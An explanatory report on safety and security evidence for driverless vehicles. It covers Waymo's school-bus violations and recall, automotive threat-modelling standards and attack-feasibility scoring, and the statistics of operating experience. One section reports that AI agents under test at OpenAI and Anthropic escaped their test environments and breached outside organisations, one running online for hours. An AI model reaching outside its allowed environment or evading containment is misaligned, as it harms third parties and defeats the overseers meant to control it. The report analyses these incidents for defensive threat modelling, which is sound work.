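On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of the incident from a media report and on 17 October opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had therefore probably happened before. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according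 to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

The investigators were right about earlier incidents. News of the Atlanta case led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review video from the cameras on its buses. A district police officer said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a Waymo car, but the video showed violations going back to the first week of classes. The district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to the station's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

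Austin ISD's lawyers complained to Waymo on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They put the rate at 1.5 violations a week and described one car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

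### The recall and the first causal model

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and correct it, a process called a recall. When the remedy is software, no car has to go back to a workshop. Waymo also owned every affected car, so it had no customers to notify and had finished the update before it filed any report. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December.

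NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

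Here, a change to the system made a sound assumption false. Engineers had changed the prediction software, and the fault appeared in a yielding feature they had not changed. As a remedy, Waymo changed the priorities so that staying still for a bus with active signals outranks moving to avoid impeding another vehicle. The same release contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which the filing does not describe.

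The explanation is plausible, but it did not cover all the violations known when Waymo filed it. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had documented 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause or lacked the evidence to connect them. Waymo also dated the first known event of this kind to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then went on, which leaves Austin's violations from August unexplained. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. The early violations were already on video and were evidence against the claim that one defect explained the problem.

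### Before and after 17 November

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that it had made software updates to improve performance around buses. The district counted five violations after that letter and concluded that the updates were not working. According to the recall filing, Waymo began installing a single update on 5 November and finished updating the affected cars on 17 November. A violation between those dates might have involved a car that still had the old software, so a violation after 17 November is much stronger evidence that the update did not work.

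The table shows what the district and news reports recorded in Austin. The school week counts are approximate and allow for the usual holidays.

| Period | State of the update | School weeks | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Not installed until the last day | 11 | 14 |
| 6 to 17 November | On some cars | 2 | 5 |
| 18 November to mid-January 2026 | On every car | 5 | 5 |
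| Mid-January to 25 March | On every car | 9 | 1 |

The first violation after every car had received the update occurred on 1 December. District officials said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. On 19 December, a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports a total of 24 violations by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes the last known violation, on 25 March.

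In January, Waymo reported "material improvement" since the update. The Austin counts only weakly support this. At 1.5 a week, there would have been about eight violations between 18 November and mid-January, and chance alone would reduce that number to five or fewer about 19 percent of the time. The drop is much clearer in the next period, which had a single violation in nine school weeks. At the rate of the previous weeks, the probability of that would be about 0.2 percent. Picking the dividing date after seeing the data exaggerates this contrast, and reporters may have missed some violations in February and March. Still, the counts suggest that the main improvement came about two months after the update.

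### A question to a remote agent

The best-documented violation after the update happened shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A westbound school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

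The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the agent answered and one behind the Waymo car, and nobody crashed.

Some accounts of this incident are less reliable. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the car behind the bus. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is premature, because the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

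The agent on 12 January advised the car but did not steer or brake it. The agent's answer was evidently enough for the car to proceed, so the agent's understanding of the scene mattered as much as the software's. In STPA terms, a wrong process model led to an unsafe command.

The recall filing does not mention remote assistance. It describes a car that is already yielding to a bus, then moves because two rules conflict. The remedy resolves the conflict by keeping the car stopped for a bus "with its red lights flashing and/or the stop arm extended". A car can follow this rule and still pass a bus if a remote assistant has wrongly told it that the signals are off. The remedy would then pass verification but fail validation, because children at the bus stop would be no safer.

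Waymo may have understood this link internally, but it left the link out of the model it gave NHTSA. The agency had already thought of it. On 3 December, nearly six weeks before the incident, it sent Waymo a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In the first, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance in detail and to give the criteria by which either the car or the agent decides that the car may proceed.

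The right fix depends on why the agent answered "No." The question combines two others, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" is correct if either is false. The agent could have looked at the wrong vehicle and answered correctly about it. Because the lights flash, a still image could have shown them off, though the stop arms would still have been out. Seeing other drivers pass the bus may have made the agent less careful. These are guesses, but each would call for a different fix. Retraining the agents, for instance, would do little about a question that they can easily misread.

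### The revised model

A revised model would describe the whole sequence from seeing the bus to driving away. The car has to recognise a school bus and its signals. If the signals are active, it stays still regardless of its other rules. If it cannot tell, it also stays still and asks an agent for help. It moves on the agent's answer only if the agent has seen enough to answer correctly and the car's sensors do not contradict the answer. Once moving, it keeps checking and stops again if it detects a stop arm.

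Each step depends on an assumption, and the known incidents cast doubt on all of them:

| Link | Assumption | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bus and sensors | The car can detect the signals from any side | Waymo said that the signals in Atlanta were not visible |
| Sensors and planner | Active signals outrank every reason to move | Waymo traced 12 citations to a failure of this rule |
| Planner and remote agent | The car stops and asks whenever it is unsure | On 19 December a car slowed but never fully stopped |
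| Remote agent and planner | The agent answers correctly | The answer on 12 January was wrong |
| Planner and later sensor data | The car stops again if an answer proves wrong | On 12 January the car kept going with the stop arms out |

The first recall addressed the second row. Waymo seems to have suspected the first row too. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that in December it tested seven of the district's buses, which Waymo described as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. The third row is the least certain, because a car that drives on without requesting help may have been confident and wrong, and nobody has published the logs from 19 December.

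Strengthening any of these links has a drawback. If a car ignores every "No" while it has any doubt about a bus, it will sometimes wait in front of a parked bus whose driver has left, and block traffic. Waymo built the features that avoid impeding other vehicles to prevent such blockages. But a needless wait delays some people by a few minutes, whereas a wrong decision to move can put a car among children, so the model should allow many more needless waits than wrong departures. A second agent could confirm each "No" before a car moves past a possible school bus, but this would help only if that agent has a better view or more time.

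### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query to investigate whether the update, the recall's remedy, was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

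The query covers 2,895 vehicles and the recall covered 3,067, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The recall count included every car capable of driverless operation that had used the releases from 20 August up to the update of 5 November. The query count is the number of fifth-generation cars that NHTSA listed eleven months later. Waymo may have retired or lost 172 cars in between, but that is a guess. Waymo reported installing the update on all the recalled cars, so the lower number does not mean that 172 missed it. The 2,895 make up nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), so the query leaves out roughly 1,000.

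NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after 17 November is hard to reconcile with the public counts. If the agency included all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must know of at least 20 incidents after that date. The public record contains six in Austin, and Atlanta's total rose from six to nine between early December and late January. Either NHTSA has unpublished reports, or it left out many of the early violations. The agency has kept its total confidential, and its summary lists only eight citations from Austin, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. NHTSA had also asked Waymo about every time a car passed a bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to do so, which would include many events that led to no citation.

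Waymo reported no collisions in any of these incidents and said that its cars' sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working as the cars passed the buses. It says that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. It updated the whole fleet within three weeks of deciding to, faster than any recall that requires owners to visit a workshop could be. In a November statement to reporters, printed in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), it said that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

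Waymo also wants to discuss how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. It has a point, since a recall report fixes one explanation and one remedy date, while the cars have presumably received many releases since. NHTSA may have to judge a remedy that no car still runs in its original form. But the fixed date lets anyone sort incidents into those before and after the remedy. A company that revised its software every month without declaring what each revision should achieve would be much harder to prove wrong.

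### No citations since March

Since the last known violation was on 25 March, Waymo's count of zero starts at the end of that month. Suppose violations occur independently and that cars in Austin still commit 1.5 a week. The probability of none in 10 school weeks is then

e^(−1.5 × 10) = e⁻¹⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. Ten weeks is a cautious figure, because about 20 school weeks passed between late March and Waymo's statement in November. The assumption of independence matters little here. If violations came in groups of three, perhaps because the same car passed the same stop every morning, there would be one group every two weeks, and the probability of none in 10 weeks would still be under 1 percent. If Waymo's statement is true, the old rate of citations in Austin has almost certainly ended. The claim would be easy for NHTSA to check and embarrassing for Waymo to get wrong.

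A low citation rate is much harder to rule out than the old rate. If the true rate were one citation every 10 school weeks, or three or four a year, Waymo would have about a 14 percent chance of receiving none in 20 weeks. Counting "since March" also makes the record look better, because the count begins just after the last violation, and any irregular series of events has a long gap somewhere.

Even a real drop in citations could have several causes. One is that the cars may have met fewer stopped school buses. Schools close in summer, so more than two of the seven months since March provide no evidence about how the cars behave around buses. Waymo refused to suspend service at the busiest hours, but it could have moved cars away from bus routes at those times without announcing it. If the number of cars in Austin grew, however, they may have met more stopped buses, and zero citations would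 be stronger evidence of improvement.

Violations also don't always lead to citations. In Austin, a camera on the bus has to record the car, someone has to review the video, and the district has to mail a notice to the owner. The district has cameras on 519 buses, but its staff still missed Waymo's violations for weeks until the Atlanta case prompted them to look. A district without cameras would rarely cite anyone. According to Waymo's filing, the company's internal monitoring found the first event that it traced to the August release, and that event led to no citation. There is no sign that Austin relaxed its enforcement after March, but anyone using citations to measure safety needs to check that the same number of buses still have working cameras and that staff still review the video.

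We also cannot tell from the zero which change worked. The November update cannot be the whole explanation, since violations continued for four months after it. Waymo may have used the data from the December tests to improve how its cars recognise signals, changed the question it puts to remote agents, or given the agents better video or new instructions. Each of these would reduce citations but leave different weaknesses. If most of the gain came from more careful agents, for example, it could disappear when the company hires new ones or opens in another city.

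### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Much of the evidence that could settle these questions is in Waymo's records, and NHTSA asked for a good part of it in December 2025. The request covers how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which software version each car was running at the time of an incident, and when it asked for remote help. NHTSA also asked for video of the remote assistance and for the date of every relevant change to the system. It set a deadline of 20 January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). With up-to-date answers, investigators could compare the explanations like this:

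| Explanation | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|
| The old conflict between rules persists | Updated cars that leave although their own logs show active signals |
| Cars fail to recognise signals | Errors that cluster at certain angles, in certain light or at certain models of bus |
| Remote agents give wrong answers | Violations that follow a request and a "No" |
| Cars meet fewer buses | Fewer encounters a week, with no change in violations per encounter |
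| Enforcement has weakened | Violations in Waymo's logs after March without citations |

The most useful figure is violations per encounter for each software version. The staged installation in November provided a small natural experiment, because old and new versions were driving in the same city on the same days. If updated cars accounted for half of the encounters in that period and the update had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that all five violations involved cars without it. If two or three of the five involved updated cars, Waymo would have had reason to doubt the update before it finished installing it. Waymo must know which version each car was running, so it could check this quickly.

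Investigators need to know remote agents' error rate as well as the bad outcomes, because a list of violations would omit wrong answers that did no harm only because the bus happened to leave first. To estimate the rate, reviewers could take a random sample of requests about school buses, watch the full video of each and decide what the right answer was. Even a low error rate can matter. If, hypothetically, Waymo's cars met 5,000 stopped school buses a week and asked for help at one in 50, agents who wrongly released one car in every 100 requests would cause one violation a week.

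Checking Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers requires a similar calculation. Its safety board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives no figures. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. Over a school year of 36 weeks, that is about 194 a week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week came to about 0.8 percent of the total. Even before the update, Waymo's cars were doing better than average if they made up more than 0.8 percent of the vehicles that met stopped buses, and worse if they made up less. Their share can't be calculated from the published figures, because the cameras count drivers who pass illegally and nobody has published a count of those who stop.

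The district has also noted that about 98 percent of the people it cites never receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received two dozen. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a fleet drives past far more buses than one person does, but it does point to a real difference. A citation gives a human driver a reason to change, and the change is immediate. Waymo's fleet improves only when engineers find the right cause, and their first explanation was incomplete. A fair test would count every vehicle, human-driven or not, that met a stopped bus at the same stops and times of day. The bus cameras could supply much of the video. On 12 January, such a count would have included five human drivers who passed the bus.

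Neither federal agency had published its conclusions by mid-November 2026. The NTSB opened its investigation in January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Its finding on the probable cause should therefore come in early 2027.

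## Revising a threat model when the attacker can adapt

A threat model describes people who may read about a fix and look for a way around it. A fix can therefore change what attackers do next, and a lack of attacks is weak evidence that the fix worked. In the school bus case, by contrast, nobody was trying to make Waymo's cars fail, and the buses kept making their usual stops while Waymo looked for the cause.

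### How analysts build and score the model

For road vehicles, the usual method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which the international standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out. Breier and Hou (2026) describe its steps in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. Analysts list the assets, meaning the parts, data and decisions worth protecting, and identify the damage that would follow if somebody compromised each one. They rate the impact on safety, money, operation and privacy from negligible to severe. Next they trace attack paths from an entry point, such as a phone app or a service socket, to the asset. They rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high and combine it with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same harm, they can use the rating of the easiest one. Finally, they decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

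Take a driverless taxi whose main computer checks every software update before installing it. The check is the asset. Suppose that altered software would leave taxis stranded in traffic, and that the analysts rate this impact as major. One attack path begins when somebody buys a used computer of the same type and disturbs the check with an electromagnetic pulse. The standard's example scoring scheme gives points for everything the attacker needs, so a high total means a difficult attack. These are Breier and Hou's reference values for this step on a computer without special protection:

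| What the attacker needs | First attacker | Somebody copying a published attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Inside knowledge | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total and feasibility | 27, very low | 11, high |

When someone publishes a working attack method, the feasibility rating rises from very low to high and the risk value from 1 to 4, even though the taxi has not changed. The rating also depends on which attacker the analysts have in mind. A score of 11 is right for an attacker who owns the computer. The score is 10 points higher, and the feasibility therefore low, for a thief who has to take the computer out of somebody else's taxi and put it back unnoticed.

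The standard's two other example schemes rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, whatever the component, so publication of such an attack does not change the ratings of a team that uses either one. Breier and Hou propose that analysts assume the attacker can copy a known method, and that they give no credit for resistance without the required evidence. They would reopen a decision when the architecture or the likely attackers change, when the design gains a new secret or security check, or when someone publishes an attack on a component family in use. They tried their method on a reference design and compared its inputs with ten published attacks, a much easier test than years of use by a manufacturer.

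### Duties after release

ISO/SAE 21434 also requires manufacturers, after release, to monitor for new security information, evaluate the events they learn of, analyse possible weaknesses and manage the ones that matter, according to Medam's *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026). UN Regulation No. 155 makes similar duties a condition of selling a vehicle, and EU law has required newly registered cars and goods vehicles to comply with it since July 2024. The regulation's requirements correspond closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

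UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment before approval, which no analysis can achieve for a vehicle on open streets. But it also requires the manufacturer to keep the assessment current. The manufacturer must continually monitor vehicles on the road, partly through their data and logs, check whether its protections still work against new threats, and report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority can order the manufacturer to correct protections that no longer work, and can withdraw its certificate if it responds inadequately. The manufacturer must also notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle's security.

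These duties last until the final vehicle of the type leaves the road. In May 2026, Germany asked a UN working group what should happen if the manufacturer closes down before then, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of days. In the taxi example, a skilled person could copy a published attack within a week.

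News of a weakness may never reach the vehicle manufacturer. Cars connect to chargers, phone apps and plug-in trackers that other companies make. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required the makers of such products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness. On Medam's reading, only a contract would oblige them to tell the vehicle manufacturer as well. Seven past cases that Medam traced suggest that the information tends to stall inside the manufacturer's own processes, for instance at its inventory of products. Outside researchers can also struggle to reach the makers of these products. One team that Medam cites studied 77 devices that plug into a car's diagnostic port and could find no contact for the makers of 30 of them.

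### How the model and the built system drift apart

A manufacturer can meet all of these duties and still have a threat analysis that doesn't match the system it built. In July 2026, PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, published an engineer's account of this problem, Ma's *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*. *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* describes a hypothetical internal connection that any program on the vehicle's computer can use without proving its identity. An attacker who had got into one program could use the connection to send false messages to the software that plans and controls the driving. In this example, the threat analysis missed the connection because the connection was two levels of detail below the architecture diagrams that the analysts used.

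This is a company's own account, and Ma presents the connection as a scenario, not as something PlusAI found in its trucks. Ma also writes that hands-on testing will disprove half of a team's initial assumptions, but gives no data for this. Ma explains more convincingly how such a gap arises. Security teams often receive the design documents but not the code. Their analysis then covers every component in the documents, so reviewers who check it against the same documents find it complete.

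Published code suggests that the scenario is realistic. In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis*, Dantas, Barner and colleagues studied Apollo, an open-source driving system with more than 500,000 lines of code. Its components communicate by publishing messages on named channels, and several components can publish on the same channel. Without further protection, a malicious component could therefore publish data that a safety-critical one uses. The researchers read the code by hand to see which messages each component publishes and reads, and built a model with 61 components. They then used STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, to identify 21 ways hazards could arise. A program they wrote found 246 attack paths that could cause these hazards, including some that nobody had reported before.

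The model allows all 246 paths, but engineers would still have to check which of them work on a real vehicle. The model also describes version 7.0.0 of Apollo, so somebody would have to read the code again for every later version. According to *Agentic Generation and Evolution of Knowledge Models* (2026), developers rarely update architecture models as fast as the software, and the two commonly diverge. Analysts can find the error by looking at the system itself, whether the model omitted something from the start, as in Ma's scenario, or became outdated later.

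### Deriving the model from the running system

*Threat modeling at run time*, by Van Landuyt, Pasquale and colleagues at KU Leuven and University College Dublin, proposes that software do much of this inspection by deriving the system model from the running system. The source code would show how developers structured the system, and configuration files would show which programs run on which machines. Logs would show which parts exchange messages, how often and with what data. When an intrusion detector reports an attack, the software would add the incident to the model as an example of a threat, prompting a new assessment of the whole system.

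The paper's example is a ship. An attacker who wants to find a particular container might go through the port's computers, but only while the ship is docked. A fake distress call can draw the ship off course only at sea. The crew may also install a wireless network that nobody had planned at the time of the analysis. A model built from the running system could include the new network and change the threat ratings as the ship moves.

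Under the proposal, the driverless taxi's analysts could change a rating before anyone publishes an attack. If a taxi's logs recorded an attempt to defeat the update check, the analysts would know that somebody has the interest and perhaps the equipment. If the attempt nearly worked, they should stop assuming that an attacker needs six months.

Van Landuyt and colleagues would eventually let the system adjust its own defences, for example by using stronger encryption in port than at sea. They warn that this would give attackers a strong reason to tamper with the threat model, since whoever controlled it could make the system lower its defences. They also expect constant inspection to slow the system down, so they suggest updating the model when particular events occur.

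The proposal is a research agenda, and the researchers have not tested it on a working system. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) describes a narrower tool for cloud software, a prototype that compares an architecture model with selected facts from a running system. Czekster (2025) points out in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* that a threat model may already be obsolete by the time analysts finish updating it by hand, which is a good reason to pursue the larger idea.

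A derived model would probably have included the open connection in Ma's scenario, but as a normal part of the system, because the system was built that way. Engineers would still need a record of the intended design to see that the connection should not be open to every program. Inspecting a vehicle also doesn't show who wants to attack it, so people have to supply that part of the threat model from other evidence.

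### Why a quiet period supports safety better than security

Suppose a fleet runs for a year without a crash or a known attack. Engineers who conclude that the next year will probably go the same way rely on several assumptions, and attackers make each one less likely to hold.

A quiet year is strong evidence that a flaw is absent only if the flaw had enough opportunities to cause harm. Suppose a suspected defect would cause one crash per million miles, and the fleet drives 10 million miles without one. If the defect existed, the chance of this would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the defect is almost certainly absent. Now suppose the engineers suspect a weakness that would let an attacker stop the cars, and there is a 10 percent chance that anyone able to exploit it tries that year. Even if the weakness exists, there is a 90 percent chance that the year will be quiet. Engineers who gave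 the weakness a probability of 50 percent at the start of the year should still give it about 47 percent at the end. Driving ten times as far would help little, because the number of attempts does not grow with mileage the way the number of slippery corners does.

For a quiet period to count as evidence of safety, somebody must also have been able to notice any harm. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a report, but an intruder who copies a secret key may leave no trace and use the key a year later. An attack may therefore have begun during a period that looks quiet.

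Estimating risk from the average of past years also assumes that the coming year will resemble the last one. Weather and traffic change, but not because a company has become famous or a city is about to hold an election. An attacker, however, can choose when to act, preparing during the quiet months and waiting for the day when stranded taxis would do the most damage. If all the cars run the same software, one method may work on the whole fleet that day, and the past average would not have predicted it.

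Last, removing one cause of harm must leave the other causes unchanged. Attackers can violate this condition because, unlike a pane of glass, they respond to software updates. Suppose somebody can read the taxi's secret key through an open service port, which scores 3 points on the standard's scale. Measuring the chip's power use while it computes can also reveal the key, and this scores 8 for somebody copying a published method. Any score up to 13 counts as high feasibility, so the feasibility of stealing the key is still high after the engineers close the port. Attackers who used the port now have a reason to learn the second method. In seven of the ten published attacks that Breier and Hou examined, the attackers used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four of the ten involved attacking a cryptographic computation. Those proportions may change if manufacturers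 secure the easier routes, so past attacks are an uncertain guide to future ones.

*Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process* (Šurković, Hanić et al.) argues that developers need to revisit an assurance case more often when it covers security, because an attacker's behaviour is unpredictable and an assumption can fail without warning even if nobody has changed the system.

Accidents and attacks differ only in degree. Pedestrians also adapt, and may step out more often once they learn that driverless cars always stop for them. Some attackers, meanwhile, hardly adapt at all. The passers-by who knock over delivery robots act on impulse, and there are enough of them for a company to count incidents per mile and see whether a heavier robot gets knocked over less. A month with few incidents in a busy district would be evidence about these people, but it would show very little about a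 skilled group that has not yet taken an interest in the robots.

### Evidence about attackers

It would be wrong to conclude that developers can learn nothing about security after release. They can hire people to attack the system, look for intrusions in its logs, follow disclosures of weaknesses and collect intelligence about who is planning what. These sources differ in what they can show, and the table ranks them from most to least informative:

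| Evidence | What a finding shows | What finding nothing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attack exercises | A path works on the current system | A team with known skill, time and equipment found no path |
| Intrusion data | Real attackers have tried or used a path on this fleet | Either nobody tried or the detectors missed it |
| Disclosed vulnerabilities | A path works on the same or a similar component | Nobody has published one |
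| Intelligence | Somebody seems to have a motive or the means | Very little |

Attack exercises come first because engineers know how hard the team tried, whereas they never know how hard anyone tried during a year without detected attacks. They can also convert the team's effort into a score on the standard's scale. Suppose an expert with specialised equipment and no inside knowledge attacks the update check on a spare computer and gives up after slightly more than a week. An attack may still be possible within a month, so the result supports a score of 14, which means medium feasibility. If the expert fails for more than a month, the score is 27 and the feasibility is very low. Both scores are provisional because a different expert might succeed sooner, but a company that has run only a one-week exercise has no basis for rating the attack's feasibility as very low.

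A confirmed intrusion is at least as strong evidence as a successful exercise, because a real attacker got in. Intrusion data as a whole rank below exercises because they are nearly uninformative when they contain no attacks. A disclosed vulnerability may affect a different version of the component or need access that no attacker of this fleet would have, so engineers have to check whether it applies. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) recommends the same check after prominent incidents at other companies, by asking "Could this kind of attack work against us?" Intelligence is the weakest evidence about the system, but it may be the only source of warning before anybody attacks.

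Together, these sources support a narrower claim than a safety record does. A company with a long safety record might claim that its cars crash at most so many times per million miles. The equivalent security claim would be that, as of a certain date, an expert with certain equipment could not find a way in within a month. This claim is useful but needs the date, because a new publication can make it false the next day.

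### When the autonomous system is the threat

So far the attacker has been a person outside the system. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that software agents under test had themselves reached outside systems. A threat model, as defined earlier, can include threats other than people, so analysts can list an agent without deciding whether it has intentions.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack disproved the assumption that the test environment isolated the agents from outside systems. OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened the security of its tests. In September, an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second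 time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the upgrades were insufficient and that OpenAI was again trying to improve its test security.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Here too, the testers had wrongly assumed that the tests were closed off from real systems. Anthropic then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, but the disclosure date does not show whether the incident happened before or after those changes.

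OpenAI's revision failed its first known test within about two months. This could have happened without the agent reacting to the new safeguards. An agent that tries many ways to complete a task may find any route that is still open, so closing the route behind one incident provides limited protection. The revised threat model should therefore include the agent's abilities and every connection out of the test environment, as it would for a human intruder. It should also include an assumption about how quickly people can detect and stop an agent that gets out, because software that can send many messages a second can do a lot in two and a half hours.

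Agents' abilities also change faster than those of most human attackers, because developers keep replacing the underlying model. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that adequate safeguards can become outdated after release unless developers retest them when something changes. The fact that an environment has contained one model for six months is weak evidence that it will contain a more capable one.

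### When a security patch undermines safety evidence

Engineers need to patch a weakness quickly when attackers already know about it, but a quick patch can create a safety problem. Suppose engineers find the open connection in Ma's scenario and make the car verify the sender of every internal message, which delays braking by 0.05 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the car travels another 0.75 metres during that delay, so its stopping distance rises from the 18.75 metres in the earlier braking example to 19.5 metres. If the safety case assumed that the car could always stop within 19 metres, that assumption is now false.

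The engineers could install the patch at once and run the cars on safety evidence that no longer applies, or repeat the safety tests first and leave the connection open for weeks. They could also install it and reduce the speed limit. At 14.8 metres per second, the car stops within 19 metres even with the delay, so this compromise would require little sacrifice. But it accounts only for the delay, which is the effect the engineers thought to measure. The new check might also reject a few genuine messages when the computer is busy, and if one of them were a command to brake, a lower speed would help little.

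The same conflict could arise in Šurković and colleagues' example, a quarry with driverless load carriers. Its safety case requires that people can stop a carrier remotely in an emergency. An attacker could prevent this by flooding the carrier's internal network with messages, and one proposed defence is to block messages that arrive in large numbers. If engineers set that filter too strictly, it could also block a stop command that an operator sends several times in a row.

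## How much operating experience a safety claim needs

After a patch like these, engineers may have to run the system again to rebuild part of their safety evidence. How long they need to run it depends mainly on how rare the harm is. Coco's delivery robots had covered more than a million miles before one crashed through a bus shelter. The record before that crash would be consistent with a robot that never drives through shelters, but also with one that does so once every 400,000 miles on average.

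### The rule of three

If crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn), the formula used earlier for Waymo's citations. To find an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, statisticians look for the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For Coco, the limit was about three crashes per million miles, or one every 333,000 miles. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit.

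Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars kill no more often than that, a developer would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Commoner harms need much less driving. The same claim takes 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

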